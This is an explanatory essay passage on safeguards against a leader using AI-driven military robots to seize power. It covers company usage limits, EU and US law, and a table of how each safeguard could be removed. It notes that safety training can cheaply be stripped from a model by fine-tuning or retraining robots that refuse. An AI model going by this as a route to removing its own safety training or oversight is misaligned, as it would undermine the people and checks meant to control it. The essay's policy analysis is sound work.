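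One danger of company limits is that they can give executives power over military operations. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to turn on his company's Starlink satellite internet near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, and his refusal affected the outcome. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. If that is accurate, officers might have had to wait for a company's permission during an attack.

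Amodei says Anthropic set limits on broad kinds of use and accepts that the military makes operational decisions, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. A limit both sides know about before signing is much less worrying than a veto during a battle, because the military can plan around the limit or buy from another supplier. Companies also have no general duty to sell weapons. If the law allows a government to identify most citizens' political views, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few obstacles left.

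A company's limit on how its AI is used is a weak obstacle, because a new chief executive could drop it or a competitor could take the contract, as OpenAI did. Companies can reasonably refuse to help with uses they think are dangerous until lawmakers decide what to allow, but these refusals would be a poor permanent substitute for a law that applied to every supplier.

### What the law covers

The EU's AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to look for missing people or victims of trafficking, to prevent an imminent attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In urgent cases police can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. The rules for searching recorded video are lighter and do not apply yet.

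Some governments bound by the Act may not want to follow it. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament let police use facial recognition to identify people at banned Pride marches, and digital rights groups argued that this broke the Act. Tens of thousands of people still marched in Budapest that June.

The EU's AI Act doesn't cover AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army lent its face-recognition drones to the police, the Act would cover how the police used them. If soldiers used the same drones to besiege parliament and called it national security, the Act might not apply. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also leaves out national defence, and it lets states exempt activities that protect national security, though these must still respect human rights law and democratic institutions. It binds only the states that ratify it. The main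 European laws on AI are therefore weakest in a case like the siege, when a government would be most likely to claim an emergency. The treaty talks on autonomous weapons might eventually cover some of this gap.

An older US law is more relevant to the siege. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the army to enforce the law at home unless the Constitution or Congress allows it. But the Insurrection Act lets the president send in troops to deal with a rebellion, and he largely decides for himself whether there is one.

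Congress was still working on rules for military AI in late 2026. A Senate committee approved some in the summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), and the annual defence bill also includes Senator Kelly's provision on human authority over lethal force. The House passed its own version of the bill on 22 July. That version would create a programme to track and fix AI failures across the Pentagon, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports, but the Senate had not yet begun to debate the bill. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) still called on Congress to add stronger limits.

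The House intelligence committee has approved a separate bill that would increase funding for spy agencies to use the most advanced AI. It would also give their inspector general more power to investigate fraud and abuse, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (2026). None of the proposals described here would clearly require a military robot to refuse an order to surround Congress.

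### Could a leader simply remove the safeguards?

A leader who wants to seize power will try to remove any safeguard in his way, and he may have years to do it. Some safeguards would be much harder to remove than others.

| Safeguard | How a leader could remove it | What it would cost him |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in a company's contract | Change supplier | Little, if another company's AI is as good |
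| The defence ministry's own rules | Have the ministry rewrite them | Very little |
| Robots trained to refuse | Retrain them | Little, if he has the model and a few willing engineers |
| Independent audits | Dismiss the auditors | Little, unless the robots need their approval to run |
| Surveillance law | Change it, or break it in secret | A vote in parliament, or the risk of a leak |
| Several suppliers | Force them to merge | A long public fight |
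| Signatures from a judge and the speaker | Coerce them, or rebuild the robots | An open attack on the other branches of government |

Safety training is easy to undo. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of it from a version of Meta's Llama 2 model for less than $200. A president who had a copy of the robots' model could remove its safety training in a similar way. This would be harder if the robots' chips ran only software signed by independent auditors, just as many phones reject unapproved software. He would then have to replace the chips in hundreds of robots, and the people doing the work might realise why.

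Leaders can also easily remove officials who serve at their pleasure. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, in one night. A judge ruled that September that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. In February 2025, Hegseth replaced the top military lawyers, who advise commanders on whether orders are legal. Neither act was a coup, but both show how quickly a president can replace people whose job is to object.

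Safeguards are most durable when several independent people control them and a leader can't remove them without doing something obvious. Even a safeguard that a leader can remove can help. If he has to rebuild 1,000 robots or arrest a judge before he can surround parliament, his opponents get a warning while the army may still include people who would refuse to help him. The warning is much less useful if he can wait for a war and call every change an emergency measure.

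Such safeguards are also easiest to introduce while nobody knows who will be in power when they are needed. The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg has argued that politicians who expect to lose elections often create strong courts as insurance against their successors. For the same reason, a governing party might accept robots that refuse orders from its own president if it feared what the next president would do with obedient ones. It would have to act before the army owned thousands of robots, because after that the president would have much more to lose by agreeing.
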